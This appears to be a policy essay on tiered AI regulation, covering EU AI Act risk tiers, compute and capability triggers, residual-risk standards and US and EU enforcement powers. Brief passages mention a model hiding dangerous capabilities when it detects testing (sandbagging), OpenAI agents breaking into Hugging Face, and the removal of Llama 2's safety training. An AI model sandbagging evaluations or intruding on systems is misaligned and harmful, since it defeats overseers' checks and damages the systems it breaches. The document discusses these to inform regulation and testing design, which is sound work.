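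Nozick admits that he has not worked out the details of his principle. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that his larger project of showing how a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights fails at every step. If so, the principle can still be a good rule of fairness between those who gain from a restriction and those who lose, but it cannot show that a government has the right to impose the restriction.

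### Grading by danger and grading by conduct

A regulator can also grade its response according to how a company behaves. The best-known scheme is the enforcement pyramid that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). At the base, the regulator gives advice and tries to persuade. If a company refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking its licence. It moves back down when the company improves. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the base, because companies would know that harsher penalties would follow if they didn't cooperate.

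The AI Act uses a different pyramid, which sorts systems by danger, so a recruitment tool stays in its tier no matter how honest its supplier is. According to Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission calls this a "pyramid of criticality". Teichmann's use of "responsive regulation" for rules whose strictness depends on risk is slightly confusing. Ayres and Braithwaite meant something closer to Mill's proposal to take away a pub's licence after repeated disorder.

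Grading by conduct has advantages. A company's record gives some evidence of how careful it is, and tests of its model's capability cannot show this. Officials also need little technical knowledge to see that a company has concealed an incident.

The main weakness of escalating penalties is that the regulator has to wait for misconduct. If a company's first serious failure might be a $200 billion disaster, a warning letter afterwards would come too late. The regulator could respond to smaller failures instead, such as skipped tests or late incident reports, but a company with a perfect record might still build something catastrophic. The threat of closure may also be hard to believe, because a government will hesitate to close a company whose models its own agencies rely on.

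A sensible scheme would set a developer's initial controls according to the danger of its system, then tighten or relax them according to the developer's conduct. A frontier developer might begin with a licence and earn faster reviews by reporting accurately. The supplier of a recruitment tool might begin by auditing itself, and have to pay for outside auditors if it falsified the results.

### Whether the AI Act really grades by risk

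Ebers agrees that riskier systems should face stricter rules, but argues that the AI Act often departs from this principle. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported his research, but his criticisms still deserve an answer on their merits. Novelli and colleagues, who work at universities, make some of the same points.

One complaint about the EU's AI Act is that it takes account of risks but not benefits. Some medical AI systems are more accurate because they use models whose reasoning is hard to follow. Under the EU's medical-device law, the maker may argue that the benefits outweigh this drawback. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act, which also applies to many of these products, allows the same argument. Teichmann thinks the Act's high-risk tier already reflects a judgment that the benefits of the uses it covers outweigh the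 risks, given proper controls. These views are compatible, because legislators may have weighed the benefits once for a whole category without letting an individual maker show that its product is an exception.

Ebers also objects that the Act lists high-risk uses in advance instead of examining each system. A program that only detects duplicate records may be classed as high-risk because of the sector that uses it, and its supplier must then show that it qualifies for an exemption. But a robot that talks to elderly people in care may escape nearly all the duties because it is not a medical device. Some of the other gaps he mentions have different explanations, such as the exclusion of military systems, which exists because the EU treaties leave national security to member states.

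Ebers's criticism of the evidence is stronger. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on public consultations, which included closed questions with suggested answers. Ebers says that Parliament and the Council later added categories with little or no justification. He concludes that the categories are a largely arbitrary political compromise, and he criticizes the computing threshold for general-purpose models on similar grounds. But compromise is not arbitrary in itself, since elected legislators are the right people to decide which risks the public should bear. They do owe the public their reasons, because nobody can check whether a restriction is suitable or necessary unless those reasons are published.

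Better evidence would not answer Ebers's objection about fundamental rights. He argues that an act either violates a right or does not, so a sliding scale of risk is a poor way to protect rights. Risk assessments also measure harm across society as a whole, so the average can hide terrible harm to a few people. This second point matters for the recruitment tool. If the tool unlawfully rejects 300 mothers among a million applicants, the rate is tiny, but each of those mothers still has a complaint. The first point is less convincing as an objection to grading, because a regulator who acts in advance is dealing with the chance of a violation, which does come in degrees.

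### How much risk may remain

Every tier short of prohibition leaves some risk, so developers need to know when they have done enough. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have made them reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) call this requirement unworkable in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, because a developer can always add one more safeguard.

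Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw on the history of medical devices. EU law requires device makers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but defines the phrase so that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The AI proposal used the same phrase without that definition. In 2010, the Commission objected to an international standard that let device makers consider the cost of reducing risk. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody could tell when to stop reducing it. Some consultants told makers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reasonably infer that a standard that ignores cost encourages companies to hide their calculations, which does little for public trust.

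British safety law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Novelli and colleagues explain that this is usually taken to mean that efforts to reduce a risk should continue until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Commission challenged a version of this rule before the European Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in 2007 without deciding whether the British approach was compatible with EU law.

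The choice of standard can matter a great deal. The table adds two more invented precautions to the example of the $200 billion disaster. In the table, a cost counts as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit.

| Precaution | Chance of disaster | Cost | Value of the reduction | Benefit must exceed cost | Cost must not be grossly disproportionate | As far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
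| Extra testing | 1% to 0.2% | $0.5bn | $1.6bn | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| Outside testers | 0.2% to 0.1% | $0.3bn | $0.2bn | Skip it | Take it | Take it |
| Rebuilding the model | 0.1% to 0.05% | $5bn | $0.1bn | Skip it | Skip it | Take it |

The British standard deliberately favours safety, which makes sense when a company profits from a risk that other people bear. It also provides some protection if the risk estimate turns out to be too low.

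Parliament proposed softer wording for the AI Act, under which developers would reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" until the remainder was "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act kept the words about technical feasibility but dropped "reasonably". Teichmann reads this as equivalent to the British standard. That is a sensible way to apply the Act, and he can point to its references to appropriate measures and an appropriate balance. But the most natural reading is stricter, since rebuilding the model is technically feasible even if it costs $5 billion. He also treats "as far as possible" as another name for the British standard, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position on medical devices.

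The acceptable level of risk will probably fall over time. The Act ties a developer's duties to the state of the art, so Teichmann expects that a bias nobody can remove today will become unacceptable once somebody finds a way to remove it.

Somebody still has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Under the Commission's proposal, most companies would have certified their own systems against standards written by technical bodies. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that such judgments depend on values as well as engineering, and want regulators and the people affected to take part. An engineer might report that a recruitment tool rejects mothers 2% more often than other equally qualified applicants, and that another $1 million would halve the gap, but deciding whether mothers should have to accept the remaining gap requires a value judgment. The Act sets no numerical limit, though Teichmann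 thinks regulators would probably find systematic discrimination unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to equal treatment.

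## What places an AI system in a stricter tier

Somebody has to decide which tier's duties a developer must meet before a regulator can judge whether the developer has reduced a risk far enough. Laws and company policies use five main kinds of trigger: the system's intended use, the computing power used to train it, what it can do in tests, an estimate of its risk, and its developer's size or spending.

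Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start with the trigger that best matches the aim of the rule, then ask how early anyone can tell whether it has been met, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Timing limits which duties a trigger can impose. For example, a developer can't follow special rules for handling training data if it learns only after release that they cover its model.

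| Trigger | Example | Who measures it first | Earliest useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | EU AI Act: tools that rank job applicants are high-risk | Supplier | At the design stage |
| Training compute | EU AI Act: more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Developer | Before training |
| Tested capability | OpenAI's policy: "Critical" cyber capability | Developer | During or after training |
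| Estimated risk | Aviation: about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Manufacturer | Before approval, given good failure data |
| Company size or spending | California: revenue above $500 million a year | Company accountants | At the end of the year |

### Intended use

The AI Act sorts most systems into four categories by intended use. It bans a few practices, such as indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build a recognition database. High-risk uses include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and policing, along with safety components of some products that EU law already regulates. Chatbots and image generators usually fall into a transparency category, which mainly requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk and is subject to almost no requirements.

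This works quite well for the recruitment tool, because its supplier knows what the tool is for before writing any code. The Act exempts some systems in the high-risk areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it does not exempt systems that profile people, as a ranking tool does.

A supplier could still try to evade the rule by selling the tool as a way to organise applications, knowing that employers will use its scores to reject people. The Act partly addresses this by making an employer take on the supplier's duties if it changes a system's purpose and so makes it high-risk, but regulators would have to discover the change. Citing earlier AI policy in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

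Definitions of use can also be far too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It covered AI decisions that could materially affect a person's access to a job or a service, and even small steps towards those decisions. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a court might have rejected this reading, but employers could not have counted on it.

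A frontier model has no single intended use, and people who plan to misuse one won't disclose their plans. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore says developers should also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. It adds that the methods for this are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its instructions and the tools connected to it. The AI Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models for much the same reason, and the main trigger for that tier is training compute.

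### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why regulators like to use training compute as a trigger. Among models of the same type, training compute correlates strongly with capability. It is also fairly easy to define and verify, and a high threshold spares small developers, who can't afford such large training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how "scaling laws" roughly predict the capabilities a training run will produce, so a government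 can prepare for a model before it exists.

For a language model, the calculation is approximately

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* counts only those.

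A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

which is below the EU's line. With 400 billion parameters and the same amount of text, the answer is 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That model is above the European line but well below the American one, so its developer would face the stricter tier in Brussels and not in Sacramento.

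The formula doesn't account for the quality of the training method. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then in two years a developer could match the larger model's capability with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the EU's line.

The formula also leaves out later training. Developers now use reinforcement learning after the main run, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that such later stages took 10% to 20% of a model's total training compute, and noted that many observers expected the share to grow. The 70-billion-parameter model would need another 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 59% of its original run, to cross the European line. California's law counts this later compute, so its trigger doesn't share the formula's omission.

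Compute that a model uses after training is a more serious omission. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP for the smaller model. If it makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time, it uses 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. That is less than one 400,000th of the training compute, yet the repeated attempts may solve a problem that a single attempt would not. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that generates reasoning before it answers, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

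Developers can exploit these gaps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to stay under a threshold, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can adapt a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or rely on extra compute when the model runs. Ansari compares the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the emerging British approach, and finds that none of them bases an obligation on the compute used when a model runs.

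Even an honest developer may be unsure how to calculate a model's total training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute another model used to write training data, and whether a stretch of training should count twice if it has to be repeated after a failure. Lawmakers can answer these questions, but their answers may differ from state to state.

The compute trigger misses small models that are unusually capable and, as computing gets cheaper, takes in large models that are no longer near the frontier. The AI Act allows for some of these errors. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below it, using criteria such as test results or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should never be the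 only trigger, but may work as an easy way to choose which models deserve a closer look.

Even as a first screen, it fails for the small biological-design model. Suppose that the university laboratory trained one billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of genetic data. The training compute is

6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × (300 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP,

more than 5,000 times below the EU's line. Biden's order had a special threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and this model is more than 50 times below that too. Lowering the threshold again would catch it along with a great many harmless models, because the amount of computation does not show whether the training data included dangerous viruses. The model also escapes the AI Act's use categories, which do not list biological design as a high-risk use and which exempt systems made solely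 for scientific research.

### Tested capability and the Astra decision

A capability trigger applies to a model of any size that can do something dangerous in tests. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, Frazier proposes special controls for AI that gives people new abilities, and ordinary law for AI that makes familiar problems worse. He would require supervised access to systems that can predict how proteins fold or optimise genetic sequences. This would cover the laboratory's model, but also many tools that only help people make medicines.

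Frazier accepts that the boundary is unclear. For example, AI can infer an illness from someone's search history. He regards this as a new threat to privacy but grants that others may see it as a worse version of an old one. A law would therefore need a more exact test than whether a threat is new.

AI companies have written more specific thresholds into their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets the precautions for a model according to its risks (Fortune, 2026). It has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, a model is Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or if it can carry out a complete attack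 on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and on expert advice. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation after further testing. Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

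A drawback of capability triggers is that they depend on test results, which come late. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but developers can't use test results to decide when to apply them until there is something to test. Compute is a less reliable guide to danger, but developers know it months earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the designation as a finding of "critical" cybersecurity risk, but the threshold measures only capability.

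### Who should decide the tier

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran many of the tests and announced the result. One clear advantage was speed, as the company went from first suspicion to a firm designation in less than four weeks. It also chose the stricter level, which meant more precautions for its own product. That is some evidence of good faith, though a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is. It would be more worrying if a company wrongly left a model at a lower level, because outsiders might never hear of it.

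Company safety policies give outsiders little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and often did not make clear who made the final decision. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could relax its standards together without any company breaking its own rules.

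The grades depend on what companies wrote down, and a company may be more careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues also note that AI risk management is young compared with the industries that supplied their criteria. But outsiders need written rules to tell whether a company has kept its word. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. The advocacy group ARI goes further, claiming that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments over the past two years.

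Government decisions are not automatically better. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria, and a court would struggle to judge whether officials had applied such criteria correctly.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways of assigning tiers. Developers can assign their own, which is quick but lacks independent checks. Legislators can write thresholds into law, which has more authority but is slow and imprecise. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that certifies each tier against published criteria. Their proposal comes from a small foundation and nobody has tried it at scale, but it divides the work sensibly. The developer supplies the evidence, independent testers repeat the most important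 parts, and a public body that answers to the legislature makes the decision, which the developer should be able to appeal.

### What capability tests can miss

Independent testers would still be limited by the tests they use. METR, a research organisation, compares AI models by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the models can complete. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

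Testers learn very little from five tasks. Suppose that a model can complete half of all such tasks, and that its results on different tasks are independent. It would complete at least four of the five about 19% of the time, and at most one just as often. With a threshold of 50%, the same model could therefore score well above or well below it by luck.

Rare successes are easy to miss as well. If a model carries out an attack in 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails all of 20 test attempts is

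0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%.

An attacker may be able to try a thousand times. Testers can also run more attempts, but a realistic test of a long attack may take days and be expensive.

A failed test can also mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. The model may succeed with better instructions, a connection to other software or more time. Negative results are therefore weaker evidence than positive ones. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network plainly has the capability, but a failed attempt shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions.

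The model may behave differently because it detects the test. Stelling and colleagues mention that an advanced system could conceal dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for signs of this, for example by comparing results with and without clues that a task is artificial. But they could not distinguish a model that hid its abilities perfectly from one that lacked them.

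Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability moves a company into a stricter tier, the company has a reason not to look for it. For some time, the public will depend on companies for much of what it knows about their models, so a badly designed trigger for the stricter tier could leave everyone knowing less. Requiring every developer near the frontier to test for such capabilities would help, because a company could then no longer avoid the stricter tier by not looking.

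### Estimated risk

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors can set limits directly on risk. American and European aviation authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they take to mean a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

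Engineers can't run a reactor for 10,000 years to see how often it has a serious accident, so they split the accident into smaller events and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a main cooling pump fails once in 100 years, the backup then fails to start once in 100 attempts, and operators fail to cope one time in ten. If these estimates already allow for any single cause that could produce several of the failures together, the accident should happen once in 100,000 years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the American nuclear regulator published in 1975.

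Estimating a system's risk numerically depends on being able to list the important ways it can fail. This is feasible for a pump, which has a limited number of faults, and there are records from thousands of similar pumps. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, and its errors may be hard to notice. To estimate the risk of a cyberattack, an analyst would need to know how many people will attempt one, how much the model will help them, and how often the defences will hold. If each of these three numbers is uncertain by a factor of ten, the resulting estimate can be uncertain by a factor of a thousand. It would be unwise for legislators to let a company's tier depend on which end of that range its analyst chose.

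The closest thing to a risk trigger for frontier AI is the AI Act's code of practice. Developers who sign it agree to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code does not define those methods and experts do not agree on them. In one adaptation of the engineering approach, assessors place a risk in a band and record their assumptions instead of calculating an exact probability. Bands show uncertainty more accurately, but a developer can still influence the result by choosing convenient assumptions.

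Most AI companies use capability as a proxy for risk. For example, they can test whether a model finds software flaws without predicting how many criminals will use it. In the scheme Stelling and colleagues recommend, a company first states the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then sets a capability threshold and the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it, and explains why those safeguards keep the risk within the stated limit.

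All twelve companies scored below 25% on the first step, defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company can therefore report that it has met every threshold even if the thresholds allow far more risk than the public would tolerate.

### The size and spending of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

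They argue in part that companies change more slowly than models. A law written around one way of building AI may be out of date within a year, whereas the list of companies that spend billions on AI is short and fairly stable. A rule for companies also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a model-based law has to specify which changes are large enough to require another report. Under a company-based law, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities it has discovered, and also before any especially risky decision.

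Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that many dangers do not come from a single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agree that auditors should examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, and that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, also played a key role. A trigger that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the unreleased model.

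Ball and Ramakrishnan think banks are a closer comparison for AI systems than drugs are. Pills don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, but a bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight. A widely used AI service similarly depends every day on its operator's security and monitoring. Bommasani and colleagues note that American law already treats banks with at least $250 billion in assets as systemically important.

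Spending is easy to audit, though a company might split it among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat businesses under common control as one. Since only a few companies work at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would probably be obvious.

It also matters whether a threshold measures spending or revenue. California reserves SB 53's heavier duties for developers that have both trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, in the previous year. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would not meet the revenue test but would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. Any fixed sum also becomes less meaningful as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a company that spent $900 million could train a model that would have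 cost $1.8 billion two years earlier.

The main objection is that small developers can be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build highly influential and potentially risky models. They also warn that tests based on headcount or total revenue would cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test based on spending on advanced AI research largely avoids this second problem, but it would still miss small developers such as the university laboratory with the biological-design model, which might spend $2 million.

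Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, a company-based law will still be necessary but may not be adequate. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict rules on possessing powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would at least spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal is therefore strong for the frontier model with cyberattack capability but doesn't help with the biological model.

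### Combining the triggers

Since every trigger misses something, most serious proposals use several. Toh and Jain would rate a system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would decide its tier. Even a small biological-design model would move up because of its field, and a developer could not lower a powerful system's tier by calling it educational. Training compute can raise a system's tier but never lower it, and tests for dangerous capabilities matter most at the boundary of the top tier.

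Taking the highest rating makes it harder for a dangerous system to slip through, but false alarms accumulate. If each of four ratings wrongly moves 5% of harmless systems into a stricter tier, and the errors are independent, the share that at least one rating moves is

1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 19%.

In the other common design, a cheap screen first picks out some models, and testers then examine only those. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a hypothetical year, 20 of them dangerous. The compute screen flags 16 of the dangerous models and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The testers then recognise 75% of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly fail 5% of the harmless ones.

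| Design | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Harmless models in the strict tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 1,000 | 15 of 20 | 49 |
| Compute screen, then tests | 114 | 12 of 20 | about 5 |
| Compute or biology screen, then tests | 168 | 15 of 20 | about 7 |

The compute screen avoids almost 90% of the testing and greatly reduces false alarms. But it misses 20% of the dangerous models, and the testers miss a quarter of the rest, so 40% get through in total. Better tests wouldn't catch the models the screen misses, because those models are never tested. In practice the screen would probably do worse over time, because developers who want to avoid the tests will learn to stay below the compute threshold.

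The last row shows the results if the four models the compute screen missed were all biological. Under a second screen, every model trained mainly on biological sequences also goes to the testers, which adds those four and 50 harmless ones. The 54 extra tests find three more dangerous models and produce about two more false alarms. A spending screen could similarly cover everything a large developer builds, including models it never releases. Adding a different kind of screen helps much more here than moving the compute threshold, because the small biological models are far below any practical threshold.

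The acceptable number of false alarms depends on their consequences. If the stricter tier only requires another round of tests, any one trigger should be enough to place a model in it. To stop a release altogether, an official should need stronger evidence, such as a dangerous result that a second team has reproduced.

A system's tier also needs review because the system can change after testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend a new review after any major change or serious incident. Such reviews are possible while a company runs the model on its own computers, but once anyone can download it, strangers can alter their copies without telling the regulator. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's downloadable Llama 2-Chat 70B model for less than $200 of computing.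 Before a developer publishes a biological-design model, the testers should therefore try to remove its safeguards and assign the tier according to what the model can do afterwards.

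## What governments may do at each tier

Placing a system in a stricter tier changes little unless the government has stronger powers over systems in that tier. In late 2026, American states could require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but no American law written for frontier models let an official order a developer to stop. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had gained that power in August. Several bills in Congress would create compulsory audits, tests before release and ways to suspend a model. None had become law by late November, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

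### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report on its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. The developer still chooses its safeguards and decides whether to release a model. If it breaks the law, the state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported the bill in 2025 because, according to its statement quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, a lack of consensus in Washington would not delay powerful AI.

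California's law is largely a way of gathering evidence. It lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence for those safeguards, and gives officials ways to check it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), presents the law as a response to the dilemma between regulating too early and too late. Singer and his colleagues call it a critical first step, which is unsurprising because Singer helped write the 2025 California report that first proposed the law's approach. But they also think California needs better ways of evaluating models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to AI that could automate AI research.

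New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to itbb's opinion newsletter *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the legislature first passed a version with mandatory safety duties and penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul replaced its text with wording close to SB 53. The final law requires incident reports within 72 hours and has penalties of up to $3 million. An opinion newsletter is weak evidence for what happened in the governor's office, but the think tank CSIS also groups the RAISE Act with SB 53. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* cites both as examples of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Connecticut has a narrower law, which Tam says covers internal channels for reporting risks and whistleblower protection.

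These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so bad publicity would hurt it more than California's fine for a single violation.

### Audits and government testing

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Such audits normally check whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

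The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would add an audit of whether the framework is good enough. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It has three tiers, and a company in a higher tier would also have to meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
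| Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The bill's tiers depend on thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that the bill would set duties according to what a system can do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them, and so could not extend the rules to a smaller developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

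The same official would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. A licensed verifier would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a sensible test, but it would require the verifier to estimate probabilities that experts dispute.

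A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. It could be sued only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. That protection may persuade more organisations to take on the work, but it would leave the government as almost the only body able to punish a careless verifier.

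LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine it with other bills for a floor vote in December.

Federal testing is voluntary for now. According to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, President Trump's June executive order called for a programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate models' cyberattack capabilities before release. A company can legally decline to take part, or release its model whatever the result. But if officials informally press a company to wait, it has no formal decision to appeal against, so the voluntary scheme protects it less than a licence would.

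On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing a condition of release for AI models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit these models to the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. The department would test for dangers including loss of control and use as a weapon. Developers who refused to take part would face daily fines, but models would not have to pass the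 tests. The department would then use the results to propose a permanent system of federal oversight.

### Powers in force in Europe and South Korea

The EU AI Act already requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

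The Commission can start by demanding documents. If these do not show whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also make the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

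A provider that ignores such a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine.

The EU AI Act places the recruitment tool in the high-risk tier, but the EU has postponed the duties for such uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until these duties apply, the supplier has few of the obligations that make the tier strict, though it must still obey ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

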